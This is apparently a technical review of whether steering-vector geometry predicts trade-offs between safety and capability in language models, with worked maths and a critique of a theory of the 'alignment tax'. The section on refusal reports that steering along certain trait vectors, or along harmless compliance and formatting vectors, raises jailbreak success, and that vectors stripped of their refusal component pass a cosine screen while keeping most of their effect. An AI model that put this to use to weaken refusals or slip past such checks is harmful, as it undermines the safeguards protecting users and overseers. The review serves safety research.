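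Young misinterprets the formulas here. The paper says that at a tax rate of 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss", and it calls an angle near zero the hard problem. But at an angle of zero the frontier becomes $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so a safety gain of 0.5 comes with a capability gain of 0.5. The quoted description fits an angle of 180 degrees. Young does take the sign into account elsewhere, in a result called negative tax, where improving a capability adds to safety because the two point in similar directions.

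Work on training gradients keeps the sign, as in Yu and colleagues' definition of conflicting gradients. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses "transfer" for when the gradients of two training examples have a positive dot product and "interference" for when it is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the distinction to safety training for reasoning models. Its method rules out only the steps that would harm reasoning, which corresponds to the table's "may rise but not fall" column.

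The problem affects any unsigned measure. A subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative, so the subspaces of a fine-tuning update and its negative overlap perfectly, even though the two updates' effects on behaviour cancel to first order. CKA runs from 0 to 1, so it has no sign either. Such measures can at best detect that two properties are coupled. Showing that they conflict requires a signed measure or a reason to expect most coupled pairs to conflict. Ong and colleagues' steering data don't provide that reason, because neither sign was much more common than the other.

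A signed cosine can do better. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each built from ten pairs of opposites. The researchers shifted a word's activation along one axis and measured how the model's ratings of that word on the other axes changed. In Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the cosine between two axes strongly predicted both the direction and the size of the change. This result supports the dot-product premise for ratings of single words, which are much simpler than refusal or honesty.

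Even a signed cosine cannot explain every side effect. It doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors, so Young's premises imply that if pushing along $v$ harms the capability, pushing along $c$ harms safety equally. But Ong and colleagues found that the two effects sometimes have opposite signs. Explaining this requires at least two vectors per behaviour, one that steering adds and another along which the behaviour's score rises.

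### Predicting losses task by task

Young's most practical prediction is that researchers can compute a tax rate for each task before safety training, $\tau_i = (v \cdot c_i)^2$, and that performance on each task will fall in proportion to its rate.

This does not follow from the premises. A shift of length $B$ along $v$ changes capability $i$ by $B\,(v \cdot c_i)$, which is proportional to the cosine, while the tax rate is the cosine squared. Cosines of −0.1 and −0.3 should therefore produce losses in the ratio 1 to 3, but their tax rates are in the ratio 1 to 9. A cosine of +0.3 should produce a gain. Ranking tasks by tax rate matches the premises only if all the cosines are negative and all the scores are equally steep, so the signed cosine multiplied by the steepness is a better predictor to test.

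*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic preferences affected three tasks differently. Performance on an extraction task changed by no more than 5 points, a task involving the JSON data format got slightly worse, and a routing task got far worse. But there are only six ways to rank three tasks, so a measure with no predictive value would get the order right one time in six. A convincing test of whether the angle predicts such differences needs many more tasks, including some that improve.

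### Two safety properties with a capability held fixed

Young also considers two safety properties that developers want to strengthen without changing a capability. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between them, and $a$ and $b$ their cosines with the capability direction $c$.

Keeping the capability fixed means that the shift must be at right angles to $c$. Only the parts of the safety directions at right angles to $c$ then matter:

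$$p_1 = v_1 - a\,c, \qquad p_2 = v_2 - b\,c$$

Their dot product is $\rho - ab$, and their lengths are $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-b^2}$. Dividing gives the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

This formula is the partial correlation, which measures how two variables are related after accounting for a third. The frontier between the two safety properties has the same shape as before, with $\theta$ in place of $\alpha$.

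For example, let $\rho = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$. The numerator is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.84} \approx 0.794$, so the effective cosine rises from 0.1 to 0.378. Young concludes that when two safety properties have opposite-signed cosines with a capability, keeping that capability fixed "strictly improves" the trade-off between them. When two safety properties conflict, the paper suggests looking for such capabilities and constraining them.

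The improvement comes only from the change of units. Young divides each safety gain by the largest gain still possible under the constraint, and the constraint lowers those maximums from 1 to 0.866 and 0.917. The best equal gain rises from 0.742 to 0.830 in these normalised units but falls from 0.742 to 0.739 in the original units. The constraint could not have raised the gain in the original units, because every shift that respects the constraint was also available without it.

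The fall is small because the two cosines with the capability nearly cancel out. Without the constraint, the shift that gives the best equal gain raises the capability by only 0.067, so preventing this rise barely reduces the gain. This result can still help developers identify capabilities they can protect with little loss of safety. But if an experiment found that constraining a capability improved both safety properties, that would suggest the unconstrained training had fallen short of its frontier, and wouldn't confirm the theory.

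Two of the paper's formal claims also fail. Young gives an upper limit on the smaller of the two safety gains, equal to $\cos(\theta/2)$ times the smaller of the two maximums when $B = 1$. In the example this limit is $0.830 \times 0.866 \approx 0.719$, but the smaller gain can reach 0.739. The formula assumes equal gains in normalised units, which here means raw gains of 0.719 and 0.761. Shifting some effort from the second property to the first raises the smaller gain.

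The claim that opposite signs always raise the effective cosine is also false. With $\rho = -0.9$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.1$, the effective cosine falls to −0.986. The proof is wrong because dividing a negative number by a positive number smaller than 1 makes it more negative. The claim therefore fails for strongly conflicting properties, where developers would most want to use it.

Capabilities that both safety properties draw on seem more important for forecasting. If $\rho$ stays at 0.1 but $a = b = 0.5$, pursuing the first property alone raises the second by 0.1 when there is no constraint. With the capability fixed, the effective cosine is −0.2, and pursuing the first property lowers the second by 0.17. The best equal gain falls from 0.742 to 0.548. Two properties that help each other can therefore conflict just because developers require a capability to stay the same, and the cosine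 between the two properties' directions would have the wrong sign to predict this.

### How the tax should change with model width

Young splits the tax rate into an irreducible part and a packing residual. The irreducible part comes from overlaps that the structure of the data makes useful, and it remains however wide the model is. The packing residual comes from superposition, which forces even unrelated features to overlap, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions $d$ grows.

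To estimate the residual, suppose the directions of unrelated features are random. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each one averages $1/d$. The cosine between two unit vectors is just a coordinate of one of them, on axes chosen so that the first axis lies along the other. Its square therefore also averages $1/d$. For $m'$ unrelated capabilities this gives

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

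where $\tau_0$ is the irreducible part. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, ten unrelated capabilities add only about 0.0024. If the number of capabilities that developers want to protect grows in proportion to the width, however, the residual doesn't shrink.

Young expects the tax rate to fall with width for arithmetic and translation but to level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. Persuasive writing and manipulation both involve modelling what a reader believes, and ordinary chemistry requires some of the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. If this is right, scaling would resolve some conflicts but not others.

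Some evidence supports the claim that overlaps shrink as models get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps between the vectors that four families of language models use to score each possible next token. In models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width. But most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so this average could fall while the overlaps between a few related features stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also note that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to grow mainly by adding layers, which would not reduce how tightly features are packed within any one layer.

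Related concepts seem to keep overlapping. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the directions for different moral foundations, which are basic concerns such as care and fairness, have an average cosine of 0.262 in the OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.240 in the one with 7 billion. Random directions in spaces of a few thousand dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so packing many directions into a limited space cannot explain these values. Either the concepts are related or the extraction method adds something common to all the directions.

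The 32 semantic axes show a somewhat larger decline in overlap. If they were all at right angles, their three main components would account for about 9% of their variation. Those components accounted for over 45% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 3,072 dimensions, and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, which has 8,192. Steering also had much smaller side effects in the larger model, but its intended effects were much smaller too, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general. Someone who measured only side effects could mistake this for a decline in overlap.

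The data alone may not determine the irreducible part. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct features that tend to occur together. When the correlations among 12 features formed a circle, narrow networks also arranged the features in a circle, so that neighbours helped reconstruct each other. As the networks' width approached 12, the features moved to right angles and the circle disappeared, although the data had not changed.

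In a larger experiment with 10,000 words from Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters in a network 200 dimensions wide, but the clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. Strong clusters returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small. An overlap that persists in wide models may therefore depend on how developers train them. If so, scaling would not remove it, but a different training method might.

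To test Young's prediction well, researchers would train one family of models at several widths, with the same data and method, and measure tax rates for many tasks. They would have to say beforehand which tasks' rates should level off. They would also need several training runs at each width, because the squared cosine of a single random pair varies by more than its average. Prompts that share a style could add an overlap that stays constant with width and looks irreducible. Researchers must also measure the losses themselves, since smaller angles matter only if the losses shrink with them.

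Existing models are poorly suited to this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys studies that relate alignment measures to model size and finds that most use only two to five sizes or mix different model families.

### Earlier findings and the lack of an experiment

Young's paper contains no experiments. Young connects the theory to five earlier lines of work, including training methods that restrict safety updates to directions that don't affect capabilities, but describes these connections as retrospective and does not count them as evidence. Any theory in which two properties go from full conflict to independence as a continuous quantity changes would fit them equally well.

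The theory fits earlier findings only loosely. For example, earlier researchers found that safety training with LoRA kept capability losses within about 1%. Young calculates that a rank-8 update in a space with 4,096 dimensions covers on average 8/4,096, or about 0.2%, of the squared length of a capability direction, and treats this as the expected loss. But the theory's gains depend on lengths, not squared lengths, and the corresponding figure for length is about 4.4%. Neither figure can be converted into lost benchmark points without knowing how steeply the score changes.

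Another connection conflicts with a finding in a paper that Young cites. Developers sometimes average a model's weights from before and after alignment training. In Young's account, moving a fraction $t$ of the way from the old weights to the new ones shifts activations by $t\delta$, which multiplies the changes in safety and capability by $t$, so each score should lie between those of the two original models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found averaged models that were more accurate than both originals and recovered much of the calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) lost in alignment training.

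Young says that the theory describes only small shifts from the original model, and that the directions themselves may rotate under larger ones. Some averages outperform both of the models they combine, which suggests that a full alignment run can already be too large a shift for the theory to describe.

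## Cosine similarity between steering vectors

The cosine between two steering vectors is the simplest measure that might predict a conflict. Researchers can compute it without steering the model. Unlike squared measures, it keeps its sign, so a negative value can signal a conflict.

### How large a cosine chance produces

The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, because its square averages $1/d$. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. Ten properties form 45 pairs, and the largest absolute cosine among them would typically be about 0.04 by chance.

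A cosine can be statistically significant and still matter little. Only about one random pair of vectors in 700 has a cosine as far from zero as −0.05, so that value is hard to attribute to chance. But if each property's score rises equally fast along its own vector, steering that raises one property by 20 points lowers the other by only 1. At −0.3, it would lower the other by 6.

The baseline of 0.016 may also be too low, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If they varied in only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors in that smaller space would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. It would be fairer to compare against the cosines between vectors for unrelated properties, extracted in the same way.

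Random vectors, at least, behave as the theory predicts. When Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, behaviour scores changed by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a median significant side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 for their real steering vectors.

### Predicting jailbreaks from the refusal direction

The best evidence that cosine similarity predicts conflicts comes from Li and colleagues, who steered six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used nine steering vectors per model, one each for sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, accepting correction, coordinating with other AIs, self-awareness as an AI, and opposing LGBTQ rights. None of these traits is refusal, but steering towards them raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points in some cases and lowered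 it by up to 50 in others.

For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests changes with the steering multiplier:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

If the attack success rate is 50% at a steering multiplier of 1.5 and 20% at −1.5, the slope is 10 percentage points per unit of steering. Within each model, a straight line was then fitted to predict this slope from the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. Steering towards refusal should lower the attack success rate, so the correlation between cosine and slope should be negative.

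Li and colleagues did this for two standard jailbreak tests and for the harmful requests on their own. The table's second-to-last column gives the average size of the change in attack success rate on the first test. The last column gives how much smaller the changes became, averaged over all three conditions, when Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors.

| Model | Correlation, first test | Correlation, second test | Correlation, plain requests | Average change, first test (points) | Reduction after removal (%) |
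|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.15 | −0.94 | −0.82 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | −0.93 | −0.97 | −0.95 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | −0.80 | −0.92 | 5.6 | 15 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.95 | −0.99 | −0.78 | 20.6 | 20 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.94 | −0.96 | −0.92 | 12.7 | 19 |

On the first test, the correlation is between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The exception is Qwen 3B, but steering changed its attack success rate on that test by only 1.4 points on average, or one or two requests out of 100, so there was almost no change to predict. Its correlations were strong in the other two conditions.

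Only some of these couplings are conflicts. The sycophancy vector points away from refusal, so steering towards sycophancy raises the attack success rate. Steering away from it should lower the rate, so developers who reduce sycophancy also get a safer model. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points towards refusal, so steering away from that trait, which is the desirable change, should make the model comply with more harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that the effects roughly reversed when they reversed the vectors. The cosine would have predicted both outcomes, provided that someone first noted which direction along each vector developers want.

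The same measure also seems to predict refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen models, steering towards opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while steering towards self-awareness, whose vector points away from refusal, reduced them.

### What nine vectors per model can establish

With only nine points, the correlations are very uncertain. If the vectors were independent, a correlation of −0.93 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to −0.99, and the interval for the −0.78 for Qwen 14B on plain requests would extend to about −0.24.

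Li and colleagues fitted and evaluated each line on the same nine vectors. That alone can't explain the result, because an unrelated predictor would explain about 12% of the variance among nine points on average, and the cosine explained over 85% on the first test in five models. A bigger concern is that the cosines fall into two groups, one on each side of zero. Any measure that sorted the vectors into the same two groups would also correlate strongly with the slopes.

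The six models also aren't six independent tests, because they share the same nine traits, and a trait tends to have the same kind of effect in different models. A simple baseline would be to predict the effect of a sycophancy vector in one model from its measured effect in another. If that worked as well as cosine similarity, the only advantage of cosine similarity would be that it can be computed without steering a model. Li and colleagues don't make this comparison.

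Their choice of layer complicates that advantage. They steered one layer per model, between 44% and 75% of the way through, and found suitable layers by testing steering on harmless prompts. A developer who had not steered the model would have to guess which layer's cosine to use.

The fitted lines also differ greatly between models. On the first test, raising the cosine by 0.1 lowers the slope by about 4 points in Llama 7B and 19 points in Qwen 32B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to alignment with the refusal direction. Vector length could also explain the difference, since a longer vector shifts activations further at the same multiplier and the cosine doesn't depend on length. On plain requests, the four Qwen models differ little, dropping 2 to 3 points for each 0.1 of cosine. A developer could therefore use the cosine to rank vectors in a new model, but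 not to predict how much damage each would do.

### Why removing the refusal component changes so little

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the changes in attack success rate, removing the overlap should prevent them. Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from the steering vectors, rather than from the model's activations, and steered with what was left. The changes in attack success rate shrank in every model and condition, which is evidence that the overlap contributes to them. But the average reduction was only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B on the first test, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

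This is compatible with a correlation of −0.95. Suppose a vector's effect on the attack success rate has two parts,

$$E = a\,c + b$$

where $c$ is the size of its component along the refusal direction, $a$ is the effect per unit of that component, and $b$ comes from everything else in the vector. Removing the component removes $a\,c$ and leaves $b$. If $b$ happens to be proportional to $c$, the correlation between $c$ and $E$ is perfect however large $b$ is.

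For example, three vectors could have refusal components of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 and change the attack success rate by +15, +5 and −10 points. The correlation is exactly −1, so the refusal component predicts the effects perfectly. But if removing it leaves changes of +12, +4 and −8 points, it causes only 20% of each effect.

Something like this would happen if refusal depended on several directions and traits such as sycophancy pushed against all of them together. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal does involve more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the component they removed. Part of the remaining effect is probably noise, since they averaged the absolute changes, so random increases and decreases don't cancel. This noise could matter in Llama 7B, where the changes were only a few points to begin with, but not in Qwen 14B.

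A vector's cosine with the refusal direction can be good enough for a forecast as long as it correlates with the real causes of damage. It stops working when vectors come from a process that breaks that correlation. For example, the ablated vectors have a cosine of exactly zero with the refusal direction, which would suggest that they are safe, but they kept 75% to 89% of their effect. Developers who screened vectors by this cosine, or adjusted vectors until they passed, would miss most of the damage.

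### A larger test with weaker results

Ong and colleagues tested the cosine on far more vectors, with 47 to 52 steered behaviours in each of three models, and found that it predicted much less. Across all pairs of behaviours, the cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours held out from the fitting. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, although steering towards refusal should increase refusal.

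Differences in how easily properties can be changed partly explain the first result. Li and colleagues predicted effects on one property at a time, so their fitted line could account for how easily that property changes. Ong and colleagues predicted effects on 67 behaviours that differ greatly in this respect. Cosine similarity is symmetric and contains no information about how easily each behaviour changes.

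The result for refusal is harder to reconcile, especially since both studies included a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Li and colleagues steered it at layer 19 of 28, and Ong and colleagues steered it at layer 13. Li and colleagues counted successful attacks with plainly harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues averaged a refusal score over six kinds of prompt, from coding questions to borderline requests, where refusing is often the wrong response. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody seems to have varied them one at a time. For now, the refusal cosine looks like a predictor only for one kind of test with one family of vectors.

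Ong and colleagues also tried five alternatives to the plain cosine, and the best explained 23% of the variance. One of them was whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction before taking the cosine. This can change the cosine substantially. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (0.33, 1) and (0.33, −1), whose cosine is −0.8. Whitening worked best on the two Gemma models and the plain cosine worked best on Qwen, so a developer would need to measure side effects to know which version to use.

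### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

Developers may also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to build compliance vectors, which make models refuse fewer innocent requests, and formatting vectors, which make them answer in JSON. Both worked as intended in three chat models, but both also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the formatting vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

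The cosine would predict the compliance result, because Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by reversing a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. The formatting result is more worrying, because the formatting vector's purpose doesn't suggest any link with refusal. Checking a vector's geometry would be most valuable in such cases.

Xiong and colleagues offer a simple account of the damage. Suppose the model refuses when a harmfulness score $w \cdot h$ exceeds some threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ a fixed direction. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the score by

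$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

If this change is negative and large enough, the score of a harmful request falls below the threshold and the model answers it. The change depends on the strength $\alpha$ and the length of $v$ as well as on the angle.

The account also implies that steering does more damage when harmful requests score closer to the refusal threshold beforehand. Suppose the threshold is 0 and steering lowers every score by 1. If all harmful requests score about 3, the model still refuses them all. If a jailbreak has already lowered their scores to between 0 and 2, the same vector makes the model comply with about half.

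This fits Li and colleagues' results for Qwen 14B. Raising the cosine by 0.1 lowered the slope by 2 points on plain requests but by 18 points on the first jailbreak test, even though both tests used the same vectors and therefore the same cosines. To forecast the size of the damage, a developer would need to measure both the angle between the vectors and the model's safety margin on each test.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

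The three properties that developers most often name together are a difficult case for cosine similarity. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, studied these properties in attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention step. For each property, they trained a simple classifier on the output of every head and kept the 15% of heads with the most accurate classifiers. In each head kept for two properties, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each property and measured the angle between the two vectors.

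The table gives the average angle over the shared heads, with the corresponding cosine in brackets.

| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and honesty | Helpfulness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64° (0.44) | 94° (−0.07) | 84° (0.11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66° (0.41) | 94° (−0.08) | 83° (0.12) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72° (0.31) | 87° (0.05) | 80° (0.18) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69° (0.36) | 89° (0.02) | 79° (0.19) |

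According to the paper's main text, helpfulness and honesty are the most orthogonal pair on average, but in all four models the pair with the measured angle closest to 90° is harmlessness and honesty. The vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness point in the most similar directions, although these two properties are the pair best known for conflicting.

The steering vectors would have predicted that conflict only if their cosine were negative. If a model lost one point of helpfulness for every three points of harmlessness it gained, and each score rose equally fast along its own vector, the cosine would be about −0.33 and the angle about 109°. The measured angles are roughly 40° smaller. Taken at face value, they predict that steering a model towards harmlessness also makes it more helpful.

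Chance doesn't explain these values. A head's output in these models has 128 numbers, so the cosine between random vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, or 5°, and averaging over dozens of heads reduces this further. Even the average of 94° for harmlessness and honesty may differ from 90° by more than chance. But at a cosine of −0.07, a gain of 14 points in one would lower the other by only 1 point.

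Ma and colleagues also steered models towards several properties at once and scored the answers to 200 questions from each of two datasets, which gives eight results for the four models in the table. Harmlessness and helpfulness scores moved in opposite directions in three of the eight. In Qwen3-8B, harmlessness fell by 6 points on one dataset and 4 on the other, while helpfulness rose by 2 and 4. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness rose by 4 points on one dataset and helpfulness fell by 4. Harmlessness and honesty also moved in opposite directions in three of the eight results, so the pair with the most similar steering vectors traded off as often as the pair with nearly orthogonal ones.

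These trade-offs are weak evidence, however. With 200 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B appeared only at the highest of three steering strengths, and at the other two both properties got worse. Harmlessness fell more consistently in Qwen3-8B, on both datasets and at every strength. But steering that model towards harmlessness alone didn't raise its harmlessness score either, which went from 58% to 57%. A poor harmlessness vector would explain the decline without any conflict between the properties.

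Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models are better evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and their results may also explain why the cosine did not show this. Training for both properties did not reduce accuracy on general instructions but greatly reduced it on dangerous requests. Ma and colleagues derived their helpfulness direction by contrasting highly rated answers with poor ones in a general dataset. They derived their harmlessness direction from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Both contrasts probably capture some of the general difference between good and bad answers, which would give a positive cosine. Neither isolates cases where helping the user means complying with a harmful request.

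Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector was also meant to make models more helpful, but it is the exact negative of a refusal vector, so the cosine between them is −1. The cosine between "helpfulness" and a safety property can therefore be about 0.4 or −1, depending on which examples researchers contrast. Before computing an angle, they have to choose examples that resemble the situation where they fear a conflict. If they already know that situation, they have done part of the forecast without geometry.

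Ma and colleagues' data also indicate that two properties can depend on the same parts of a model even when their directions there are nearly orthogonal. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so each property's list has about 154. Harmlessness and honesty share 95 of them, while two random lists of that length would share about 23. Suppressing the heads for any one of the three properties also affected the other two, which Ma and colleagues attribute to this overlap.

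### When steering vectors are reliable enough to compare

Even with the right examples, a steering vector is an estimate, and errors in it change its cosine with other vectors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studies these errors in Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the test questions it moved the model away from the intended answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

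Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours were easier to steer. Each training question gives a difference between two activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way. It also worked better when the steering direction clearly separated activations for answers that show the behaviour from activations for answers that don't. Researchers can compute both measures before steering to check whether a cosine is worth computing. If the differences scatter widely, no single direction represents the behaviour.

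Directional agreement also determines how many examples a vector needs. Suppose each difference is the true direction plus independent noise at right angles to it, and that a single difference typically has a cosine of $c$ with the true direction. Averaging $n$ differences divides the squared length of the noise by $n$, so the cosine between the average and the true direction is

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1 - c^2}{n\,c^2}}}$$

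With $c = 0.5$, ten examples give 0.88 and a hundred give 0.99. With $c = 0.2$, ten examples give only 0.54, and reaching 0.95 takes more than 200.

This noise makes properties look more independent than they are. If two vectors have independent errors and reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, their measured cosine is about $R_1 R_2$ times the true one. A true cosine of −0.4 would shrink to −0.12 if both reliabilities were 0.54, so a developer might dismiss a serious conflict as minor.

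A few hundred examples seem to be enough to produce a stable steering vector. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while repeated samples of 200 to 500 gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that 150 examples gave a cosine above 0.95 with a 500-example vector for most behaviours. The 0.95 figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 examples.

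More examples don't remove errors caused by the prompt format. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour with seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet steered about equally well on average. According to the thesis, the cosines vary partly because of the token position. When the prompt already includes the answer, the activation reflects what the model does after answering. Otherwise, it reflects the choice of an answer.

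This also affects Li and colleagues' cosines, which compare trait vectors taken from the token of the answer letter with a refusal direction taken from the last token of a request. The mismatch may have made the cosines smaller. If so, the strong correlations are more impressive, but any fixed cutoff for a "safe" cosine is hard to defend.

The extraction method can matter as much as the prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built two vectors for each of five traits in two models, one from the difference in means and one from the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered outputs scored similarly. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B the cosine was −0.32, so forecasts based on the two vectors could easily have opposite signs.

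Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the part of a steering vector that has no effect on the output. For small changes, steering with $v$ changes the model's output by $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, adding $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the output the same but changes the vector's angle with other vectors. The argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less than it appears to, because it compares the two steered outputs with each other, and two vectors that both did very little would also count as equivalent.

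*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a clearer example of such an inert component. The study compared 14 directions for the same behaviour, including the difference in means and one that detects the behaviour well. It predicted each direction's steering effect from both the direction's cosine with the difference in means and how hard one could push along the direction before side effects reached a set limit. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in all six cases, but the predictions for Gemma were consistently too low because a large part of the difference in means neither helped detect the behaviour nor steered it.

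Suppose only the first of two coordinates affects behaviour. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) then have the same effect, but their cosine is 0.32. A cosine of 0.32 could therefore mean complete overlap in one model and slight overlap in another. Researchers can get some idea of which case applies by extracting each property's vector in several ways and comparing the results. If two vectors for honesty have a cosine of only 0.07, a cosine of 0.07 between honesty and harmlessness is no evidence that those properties are independent.

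## Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If two steering vectors are orthogonal, adding one of them to an activation doesn't change the activation's dot product with the other. For vectors $v$ and $r$ with $r \cdot v = 0$ and any multiplier $m$,

$$r \cdot (h + m v) = r \cdot h$$

The equation covers only one dot product at one layer, so it doesn't show that the two properties are independent or that developers can skip testing them together. Behaviour also depends on how the model reads the activation and what later layers do with it, and $r$ may not capture everything that matters about its property.

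### The angle depends on the inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, examined the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The model turns the text so far, $x$, into a context vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and the probability of that word is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$$

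Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the transpose of $A^{-1}$ leaves the dot products between word and context vectors unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. The training objective depends only on those predictions, so it has the same value for both versions, but the angles between word vectors can be very different.

Suppose a toy model represents king as (0, 0), queen as (2, 1), and their French equivalents roi and reine as (1, −2) and (3, −1). Going from male to female adds (2, 1) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (1, −2) for both genders, so the two differences are orthogonal. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector doesn't change the model's behavior, because the dot products between them stay the same. For example, the context vector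 (2, 3) becomes (1, 3), and its dot product with the gender difference is 7 before and after. But the gender and language differences become (4, 1) and (2, −2), and the angle between them falls from 90 to 59 degrees.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other, as gender and language can in the toy vocabulary. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because the same word can't make both changes. They call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

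To estimate it, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French gives no information about its gender. This leaves some freedom in how to scale the concepts, and the simplest choice gives

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top \,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, b$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In the rescaled vocabulary, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 5 and 1.25. The causal inner product of (4, 1) and (2, −2) is $8/5 - 2/1.25 = 0$. It is also 0 in the original vocabulary, because rescaling the vectors changes the covariance matrix to match.

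Adding the gender difference (4, 1) to a context vector in the rescaled model would favour queen over king, but it would also favour French, because the dot product of (4, 1) with the language difference (2, −2) is 6. Multiplying the gender difference by the same matrix, $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, gives a better steering vector, (0.8, 0.8). Its dot product with the language difference is 0, so adding it would favour queen without also favouring French.

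Park and colleagues tested their causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, and most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in this model, with some errors. In Gemma-2B, the dot product did not reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still did. So whether the ordinary angle is good enough depends on the model.

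*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this kind of orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", including where it should not. Near-zero values are weak evidence because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. The larger values within groups of related concepts are better evidence because chance would not produce them.

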